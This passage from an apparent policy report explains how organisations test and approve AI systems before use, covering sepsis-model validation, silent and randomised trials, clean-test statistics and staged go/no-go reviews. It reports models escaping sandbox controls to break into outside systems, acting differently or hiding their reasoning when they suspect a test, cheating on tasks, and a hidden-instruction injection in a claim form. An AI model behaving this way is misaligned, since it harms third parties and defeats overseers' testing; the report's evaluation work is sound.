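These positions are compatible, because OpenAI defends limited use and the institute objects to broad use without prior assessment. A lab could test a model, let a few people use it under close watch, and then decide from what it learned whether to give everyone else access.

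The evidence for OpenAI's claim is fairly strong. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different model, after a review designed to catch this kind of problem. But learning this way has drawbacks. OpenAI could not take back a method that competitors had already read, and Anthropic's staff lost evaluations that their colleagues were running.

Labs could also find some of these failures with less risk. Anthropic's retrospective recommends rehearsing its tests on earlier versions of a model, and the company is investing in more tests inside the tools that staff use. OpenAI's replays show that a lab can rerun realistic work under extra safeguards. Neither method requires staff to rely on the model's output, and a lab could finish both before giving the model to thousands of people.

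Broad use would still uncover some rare failures that a small group would never encounter. But it also gives the model more chances to do harm, so a lab should have to justify widening access with evidence from the limited stage. Anthropic skipped most of that stage with Mythos Preview, going from a day of review to widespread use. OpenAI seems to be moving towards separate decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and release, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before certain training runs continue.

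### How far to trust the companies' accounts

A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so these reports are good evidence that the failures happened, but much weaker evidence of how common or serious they are. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of affected organisations, partly because those organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The companies themselves judged the impact "minimal" and the severity "low".

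A company may not know about all of its own incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three of the four cases of unauthorised access. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Without the work for METR, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

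Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be unfair, because a lab that monitors its models and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The companies that didn't answer the institute's survey could have excellent internal controls or none. The five sets of answers and a few detailed accounts show that Anthropic relied on tests during training until February 2026, and that outside tests at OpenAI came after broad internal use. This evidence is too limited to show how often labs let staff use a model without a separate decision.

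Outside assessors could eventually provide better evidence than a company's answer to a survey. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If OpenAI lets them see when staff first got access to each model and which tests the model had passed by then, they could check whether the tests came before access.

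## What tests before use can show

An organisation can test an AI system carefully and still learn little about how well it will perform the intended task. A supplier's benchmark measures performance on the supplier's examples, while a trial among staff can show whether the system improves their work. Tests closer to real use generally cost more and take longer, but they reveal problems that cheaper tests can't.

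### Supplier benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The supplier runs its system on them and publishes the score, so buyers can compare products before buying. The score measures performance only on those tasks, and the supplier chooses which scores to publish.

Suppliers of systems that predict events often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a system that predicts an illness, the AUROC is the chance that it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later developed the illness than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1.

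*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found 22 outside studies of predictive models sold by Epic, the hospital records company. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.89 for its end-of-life model, but three outside studies gave a pooled figure of 0.76. For a model that predicts missed appointments, Epic's figure was 0.77 and the outside figure was 0.62. For a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, Epic's figure of 0.80 was very close to the outside figure of 0.79.

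The gap for the end-of-life model may be due to which patients were studied, so it doesn't show that Epic measured badly. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. In the third, which covered adults aged 65 and over, the model scored 0.82. Ranking very ill patients against each other is probably harder than telling them apart from healthier ones, so a buyer needs to know whose records the supplier used.

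### Red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a system fail. At the benefits agency, they might submit a claim form with a hidden instruction to treat the claim as genuine, then check whether the assistant follows it. Such a test shows whether someone can make the system fail and how much effort it takes.

Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. That is progress, although they still found jailbreaks in the newer models.

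Red-teaming can't give a failure rate for ordinary work, because testers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. A caseworker might process claims for years without seeing such an input. An unsuccessful attack also doesn't prove much, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

### The Epic sepsis model

Local validation on past cases shows whether a system works on the people it will affect. Many American hospitals don't validate every predictive model this way, and the history of Epic's sepsis model shows what they can miss.

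Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to build a model that predicts sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 admissions at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, missing about 1,700 of roughly 2,500. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

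University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A model can be good at predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis and still be little help to a nurse who needs to know which patients are getting sick.

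The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little. A test that counts such alerts as successes will overstate the model's usefulness.

Results varied so widely between hospitals that one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's. In a study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across the outside studies cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure is worse than guessing, and the highest matches Epic's best figure.

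Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it to their own past patients. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

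| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters without sepsis that the model flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results supported Epic's figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. Unlike the first version, it also did fairly well at flagging patients before their doctors had started testing or treating them for sepsis.

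Hospitals would still need to test the model themselves. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

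Evaluators also choose what to count as one prediction. The table counts each encounter once, however many alerts it produced, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold. A hospital that silences repeat alerts will spare its nurses many of these, but the remaining alerts won't be more accurate.

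Wong and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had switched on the new model, so even this careful study came too late to inform the decision to deploy it. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At MetroHealth, the model had its best AUROC and wrongly flagged the smallest share of patients. But its flags were correct less often there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer. When few people have a condition, even a small error rate among everyone else produces many false alarms.

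The benefits agency faces the same problem with fraud. Suppose it receives 50,000 claims a year, and its assistant flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones.

| | If 1% of claims are fraudulent | If 10% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 450 | 4,500 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 45,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,475 | 2,250 |
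| Share of flags that are right | About 15% | About 67% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both columns. With 1% fraud, investigators would open 2,925 files and find that 2,475 of the claimants had done nothing wrong. With 10% fraud, two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

In the 1% case, this assistant classifies 47,475 of the 50,000 claims correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. An approver should therefore ask how many flags the agency will get in a year and what share will be right.

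The agency might get closer to the 10% case by running the assistant only on claims that staff have already referred as suspicious. But the 5% error rate might not stay the same, because the assistant would probably flag more of the honest claims in a group that already looked odd to caseworkers. This would be a different use and would need its own test.

Fraud is also harder to label than sepsis. If the agency tests the assistant on past claims, its records will list undetected fraud as honest. The assistant will then be marked wrong for flagging those claims and will score well if it misses the same kinds of fraud that investigators missed. The agency could reduce this problem by fully investigating a random sample of claims, including ones nobody suspected.

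### Silent trials

Past records can be misleadingly tidy. For example, a patient's file may list a test result under Monday even though the laboratory didn't send it until Tuesday. A silent trial avoids this problem by using live cases. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, such a trial shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

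Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the actual stays month by month. Hiding them mattered because a doctor who saw a prediction of five days might have planned to discharge the child on day five, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

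The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study moved their alerts to the second version of Epic's model and kept the first running silently in the background. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. The researchers wanted to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. A silent trial is therefore much easier to arrange before an organisation starts relying on a system.

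For the fraud assistant, a silent trial would show how many flags it raises each week and whether it misreads scanned letters. To find out how many of the flags were right, investigators would need to check some flagged and some unflagged claims without knowing which were which.

A silent trial can't show what people will do with the outputs. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use in a laboratory can't directly show that the AI saves pathologists time.

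### People working with the system

People may still get poor results with a system that performs well on its own. To find out how people use a system, researchers give staff realistic cases, let only some of the staff use the system, and compare the two groups' work.

In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it may have ignored good suggestions or asked poor questions. Newer models and better training might narrow the gap. But a hospital that had tested GPT-4 only on its own would have greatly overestimated how much it would help doctors.

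Organisations can also have experts review a system's suggestions blind, which is cheaper. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past appointments. For each appointment, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from either one of two AI models or the clinicians who had treated the patient. Without knowing the source, they marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. Such a review shows whether experts find the suggestions sensible, but not whether they would make better decisions with them.

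The benefits agency could use a similar design to test its human review. It could give investigators a set of claims with some deliberately wrong flags and count how many of the wrong flags they reject. If they uphold nearly all of them, the agency shouldn't rely on human review to protect claimants.

### Pilots

A pilot can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. It also shows whether staff want to use the system. It is weaker evidence of benefit unless the organisation has something to compare the results with.

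In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot, with 1,000 licences, and did not find robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity. Both findings could be true, since people may spend the saved time on other things.

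People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The AI evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 real tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's models. But the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust a pilot that relies on a satisfaction survey.

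### Randomised trials

A randomised trial gives the system to people, cases or offices chosen at random. The groups with and without the system should otherwise be similar, so a large enough trial can show whether the system caused a difference in results.

One of the best examples is the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. In results published in 2025, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

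Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. In results published in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, and a hospital with different machines or less experienced radiologists might do worse.

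Even Epic's first sepsis model looks better in a randomised trial than its AUROC would suggest. A trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary sepsis care or to the same care plus an early warning that also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The trial was small and in one emergency department, where sepsis tends to be easier to predict, and the pharmacist may explain much of the improvement. But it shows that a mediocre predictor can help when someone is ready to act on its warnings, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model is useful.

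*Transforming sepsis management* reports that under 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US regulator are supported by prospective trials. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and suggests silent trials as a safer way to learn about a model first. An agency does not need a randomised trial to approve an assistant that takes meeting minutes. To test an assistant that flags fraud, the agency could introduce it in half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare how much fraud each half finds and how long honest claimants wait.

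### What a clean test proves

Sometimes a test finds no failures. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models for sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and confirmed no cases. How reassuring such a result is depends on the number of trials.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

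After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts. If the benefits agency ran that system on 50,000 claims, it could expect 500 failures. The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the agency would need 3,000 clean trials, and for one in 100,000 it would need 300,000.

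These numbers are reliable only if the trials are sound. Running 30 claims ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because a system that handles a claim well once will probably handle it well again. The claims should be a random sample of real ones, and someone has to check each result properly, since a failure that nobody notices is counted as a success. Trials should also last as long as the real task, because some failures, like those that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, can develop over hours of work.

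### When a model suspects a test

Testers also have to assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This assumption is usually safe for a sepsis model, which only turns patient data into a score, but less safe for large language models, which can often distinguish tests from real use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

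The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, and doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. A model that wondered about tests just as often during real work couldn't treat the two differently. Testers therefore also need to know whether models can tell tests from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that AI models can often tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than that developer's older ones. The models were asked directly about transcripts they were shown, so the study doesn't measure how often they think about tests unprompted.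 But several of these models are now well behind the best available ones, which are probably better at telling the two apart.

A model's written reasoning won't always reveal that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed in only 2.3% of interactions that it thought it was being tested.

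A behavioural test is less informative if an AI system acts differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission in 5% of real sessions but never when it suspects a test. A tester who ran 3,000 obviously artificial sessions would see no deletions and put the upper bound on the deletion rate at 0.1%. The true rate would be 50 times that bound, and running more sessions of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

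There is some evidence of this behaviour in current models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected its predecessor, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not mean much.

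*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates how well the model behaves.

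The result of a test before use could well be too harsh. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and misstating the test's purpose made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour.

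A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also be more reckless. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

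Testers can reduce the problem by using real work. In a silent trial, the benefits agency's assistant would read genuine claims that arrived in the usual way, so it would have few signs that it was being tested. This is harder to arrange for an agent that sends emails or changes records, because the testers have to block or fake the effects of its actions. If its emails never get a reply, the agent may detect that it is in a test.

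## How a go/no-go decision can be designed

OpenAI, the hospital system Duke Health and Britain's nuclear regulator each require approval at certain points before a system can move to the next step. They differ on who approves and how much evidence is enough. Their designs can help the benefits agency work out how to decide on its fraud flags.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the controls isolating it from the internet during a hacking evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since described three stages that a model goes through: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

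During research at OpenAI, a model works in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk and requires different evidence. Before a model leaves isolation, testers check whether it tries to get around restrictions, replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and assess how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews the alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

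Under this scheme, OpenAI can finish training a model without having approved it for staff. But the stages are broad. Approval for internal deployment covers both an engineer who wants old code explained and an agent that changes the company's own infrastructure. Staff who use OpenAI's coding assistant normally have to turn on Auto-Review, which sends risky-looking actions back to them. It checks individual actions, so it doesn't determine in advance whether a whole task is sensible to delegate.

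OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the company's leadership. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. The group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The weakness is that the executives who make the final decision also have to keep up with competitors, and they can reject the group's advice when it is inconvenient.

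OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because executives who have to explain exceptions will make fewer of them.

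A company can also change the rules for the decision. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model came near that level. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, since the old framework had left those safeguards to be specified later and the company now needed them. Even so, the people who want a model approved shouldn't be able to change the approval criteria during testing.

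### Safety cases and vetoes

In its September guidelines for training runs, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. An organisation could use the same procedure to approve a task. The guidelines' long-term goal is a full safety case, a practice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

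According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. By comparison, the independent reviewer under M-25-21 can only comment. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

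Giving several reviewers a veto stops more flawed requests, but it also blocks more sound ones. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of overlooking a serious flaw, all three will overlook it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if each also refuses 10% of sound requests, together they will block about 27% of them. Real reviewers read the same file and talk to each other, so they would probably catch fewer flaws than this. Several vetoes make sense for a rare decision with grave consequences, but an agency that required them for every chatbot would block many sound requests.

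The guidelines also require the training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If staff discover something that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a prepared plan for pausing all the runs it affects.

### The internal-use risk report

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the think tank IAPS, proposes a single report that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules on internal use. A developer would write one whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that the model is safe to deploy. Developers would share indicators of insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

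Such a report would make a good evidence file. But it can't block a deployment by itself, and the people writing it would be arguing for a deployment that their employer wants, so the company also needs someone to read the report who can refuse the deployment. A change of model triggers a new report, but a company might not think to write one when it gives the same model a new job.

### A hospital committee and a nuclear reactor

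Duke Health, in North Carolina, approves clinical algorithms in steps, a process Bedoya and colleagues described in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2022. A team develops a model, runs it silently, uses it on a limited scale to see whether it helps, and only then puts it into general use. An oversight committee reviews the evidence between these stages. According to the paper, the committee had taken on 52 models since January 2021.

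The order is sensible because a team has to provide evidence only when that evidence can exist. It doesn't have to prove that a model improves care before a silent trial, which can't affect care. By the time the committee considers general use, it has results from Duke's own patients. The committee is separate from the team proposing the model, although both work for the same health system.

British nuclear reactors are subject to a stricter go/no-go decision. Operators must shut them down periodically for inspection, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its consent before a restart. In 2018 the energy company EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B, in Scotland, and found more cracks than it had expected in the graphite bricks of the core. In a severe earthquake, damaged bricks might have obstructed the control rods that stop the reactor. EDF had to make a new safety case,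 and the reactor stayed off for more than two years. In August 2020 ONR let it run again, but only for about six months.

EDF owned the reactor, which had run for four decades, and lost money every day it sat idle, but the company still needed permission to restart it. A benefits agency can't spend two years on a fraud tool and doesn't need to, but it can copy the short approval and the rule that the system stays off until someone authorizes its use.

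| | OpenAI's staged reviews | OpenAI's safety case guidelines | Internal-use risk report | Duke Health | British reactor restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model moving to staff use or to release | Starting or continuing a frontier training run | Internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model | A clinical algorithm moving to its next stage | The end of a shutdown for inspection |
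| Evidence file | Tests of the model and its safeguards | A safety case, a dissent report and the team's reply | An argument that the model is safe, with risk indicators | Results on local patients, then from silent and limited use | Inspection results and a safety case |
| Decider | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The developer | An oversight committee | The regulator |
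| Independence | Internal, with board oversight and some outside tests | Internal, with access for auditors | The developer writes it, and regulators may read it | Separate from the model's team, but within the health system | Outside the company |
| If nobody decides | The model stays at its current stage | The run doesn't start, and unanswered alerts pause it | The report alone stops nothing | The algorithm stays at its current stage | The reactor stays off |
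| Who can override | Leadership can reject the group's advice | Company leaders could change the guidelines | The developer | Presumably the health system's leaders | Not the operator |

### What the agency has to settle first

The request should describe one narrow use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as a form of deployment, so a safety case can cover a task as well as a release. For example, "Investigators in the housing team may use this version of the assistant to pick new claims for a human check" gives testers something to measure and shows a caseworker that disability claims aren't included, while "AI support for the claims department" is too vague to test.

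An agency should require more evidence before deploying a system if an unnoticed error would do more harm. It can ask what would happen if the system were wrong for a month without anyone noticing. With the fraud flags, a few hundred people might have to wait for their rent money.

The person who decides shouldn't be the one who wants the tool. That rules out the head of investigations, and probably the head of claims, who is also under pressure to catch fraud. A better choice is someone responsible for both fraud losses and claimants' complaints, perhaps a deputy head of the agency. The agency could also adapt OpenAI's dissent report by giving an analyst two days to argue against the request.

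For the most serious uses, the agency might want an outside reviewer, though a reviewer can check only what the organisation lets them see. OpenAI's protocols for its four embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three labs intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and having embedded assessors goes at least a step further.

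The decision-maker should record a yes, a no or a limited yes, with the reasons. A limited yes has to state its limits. "Approved, subject to monitoring" is a full yes, because nothing in it would stop the use. Recording a refusal is useful because another office may make the same request next year.

If the decider doesn't answer, the use shouldn't start, but organisations under pressure tend to reverse the burden of proof. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, later told the presidential commission that they had ended up trying to prove the boosters wouldn't work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases where the company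 did the opposite, treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

### The decision on fraud flags

The head of investigations asks to run the assistant on all 50,000 claims the agency receives each year. As in the earlier example, 1% of claims are fraudulent, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Each fraud it catches saves the agency $2,000. Each false flag costs $400, which covers the investigator's time and an allowance for harm to the claimant. The table compares this version with one that catches the same amount of fraud but flags only 2% of honest claims.

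| | 5% of honest claims flagged | 2% of honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 450 | 450 |
| Savings | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,475 | 990 |
| Cost of false flags | $990,000 | $396,000 |
| Net result for the year | –$90,000 | +$504,000 |

The answer for the first version is no. It would lose $90,000 a year even though it caught nine frauds out of ten.

The break-even point is the false-flag rate at which savings and costs are equal:

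f = (p × s × B) / ((1 − p) × C)

Here p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s is the share of frauds the assistant catches, B is the saving from each fraud caught, and C is the cost of a false flag. With the agency's figures, the break-even rate f is 18 divided by 396, or about 4.5%. This result is sensitive to guesses the agency may have made quickly. If only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, or if a false flag cost $800, the break-even rate would be about 2.3%, and the better version would barely pass.

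The agency should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the sponsor will find reasons to accept whatever result the system gets.

Now suppose the supplier offers the better version, and the agency pilots it before allowing wider use. Investigators check every claim in the pilot, so they know which were honest. The assistant's error rate is 2% whether it wrongly flags two of 100 honest claims or ten of 500, but the two results don't support the same decision, because the true rate is less certain with only 100 claims.

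With two false flags in 100, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is near 7%. (This is the top of the usual two-sided interval, so it is slightly more cautious than the one-sided bound for tests with no failures.) At 7%, the agency would wrongly flag 3,465 claims a year and lose $486,000. With ten false flags in 500, the upper limit is about 3.7%, and the agency would still gain about $167,000 at that rate, so only the larger pilot supports deploying the system.

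If each full check costs $300, checking 500 claims in the larger pilot costs $150,000, which a small agency might find hard to justify. That is still less than a third of what wrongly deciding to deploy the system could cost in one year.

Neither pilot can do much to confirm that the assistant catches 90% of fraud, because 500 ordinary claims would contain only about five frauds. The agency could test this on past cases. If the assistant caught 180 of 200 known frauds, the lower 95% confidence limit on its catch rate would be about 85%. At that catch rate and the 3.7% false-flag rate, the agency would still be roughly $117,000 ahead. The real catch rate may be lower, though, because known frauds are the kinds that investigators already know how to find.

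The agency keeps the savings, while much of the harm falls on the roughly 990 honest claimants it would flag each year. The deputy head could reasonably require that payments continue while an investigator checks a flag. Some fraudsters would get an extra payment, but no honest claimant would miss the rent because of a mistaken flag. A sensible decision would be to approve deployment for six months and for housing claims only, assuming that the pilot used housing claims.

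### Why minutes need only a standing approval

The agency doesn't need these calculations for the minutes of staff meetings, where mistakes are easy to correct and don't affect claimants. If each of the 3,000 account holders had to submit a request that took half an hour to process, the agency would spend 1,500 hours approving a use whose mistakes a colleague can correct by email.

A *standing approval* covers everyone who does the same low-risk task under the same conditions. It is still a decision because someone has looked at the task and written down what the approval excludes. The two records might look like this.

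| | Minutes | Fraud flags |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Drafting minutes of internal staff meetings | Picking new housing claims for an investigator to check |
| Users | Anyone with an account | Named housing investigators |
| Data | Recordings and notes of the meeting | Housing claims |
| Not covered | Hearings, disciplinary meetings and discussion of claimants' cases | Other benefits, or stopping a payment because of a flag |
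| Evidence | A few weeks of drafts that attendees checked | The 500-claim pilot and the 200 known frauds |
| Decider | The head of administration | The deputy head of the agency |
| Decision | Standing yes | Yes, for six months |
| Ends early if | The product gains a feature that changes the task | The model, data, users or task change, or false flags exceed 4% |

The row on what is not covered probably matters most for minute-taking. Without it, someone will eventually use the assistant to write up a claimant's hearing, believing that this counts as taking minutes.

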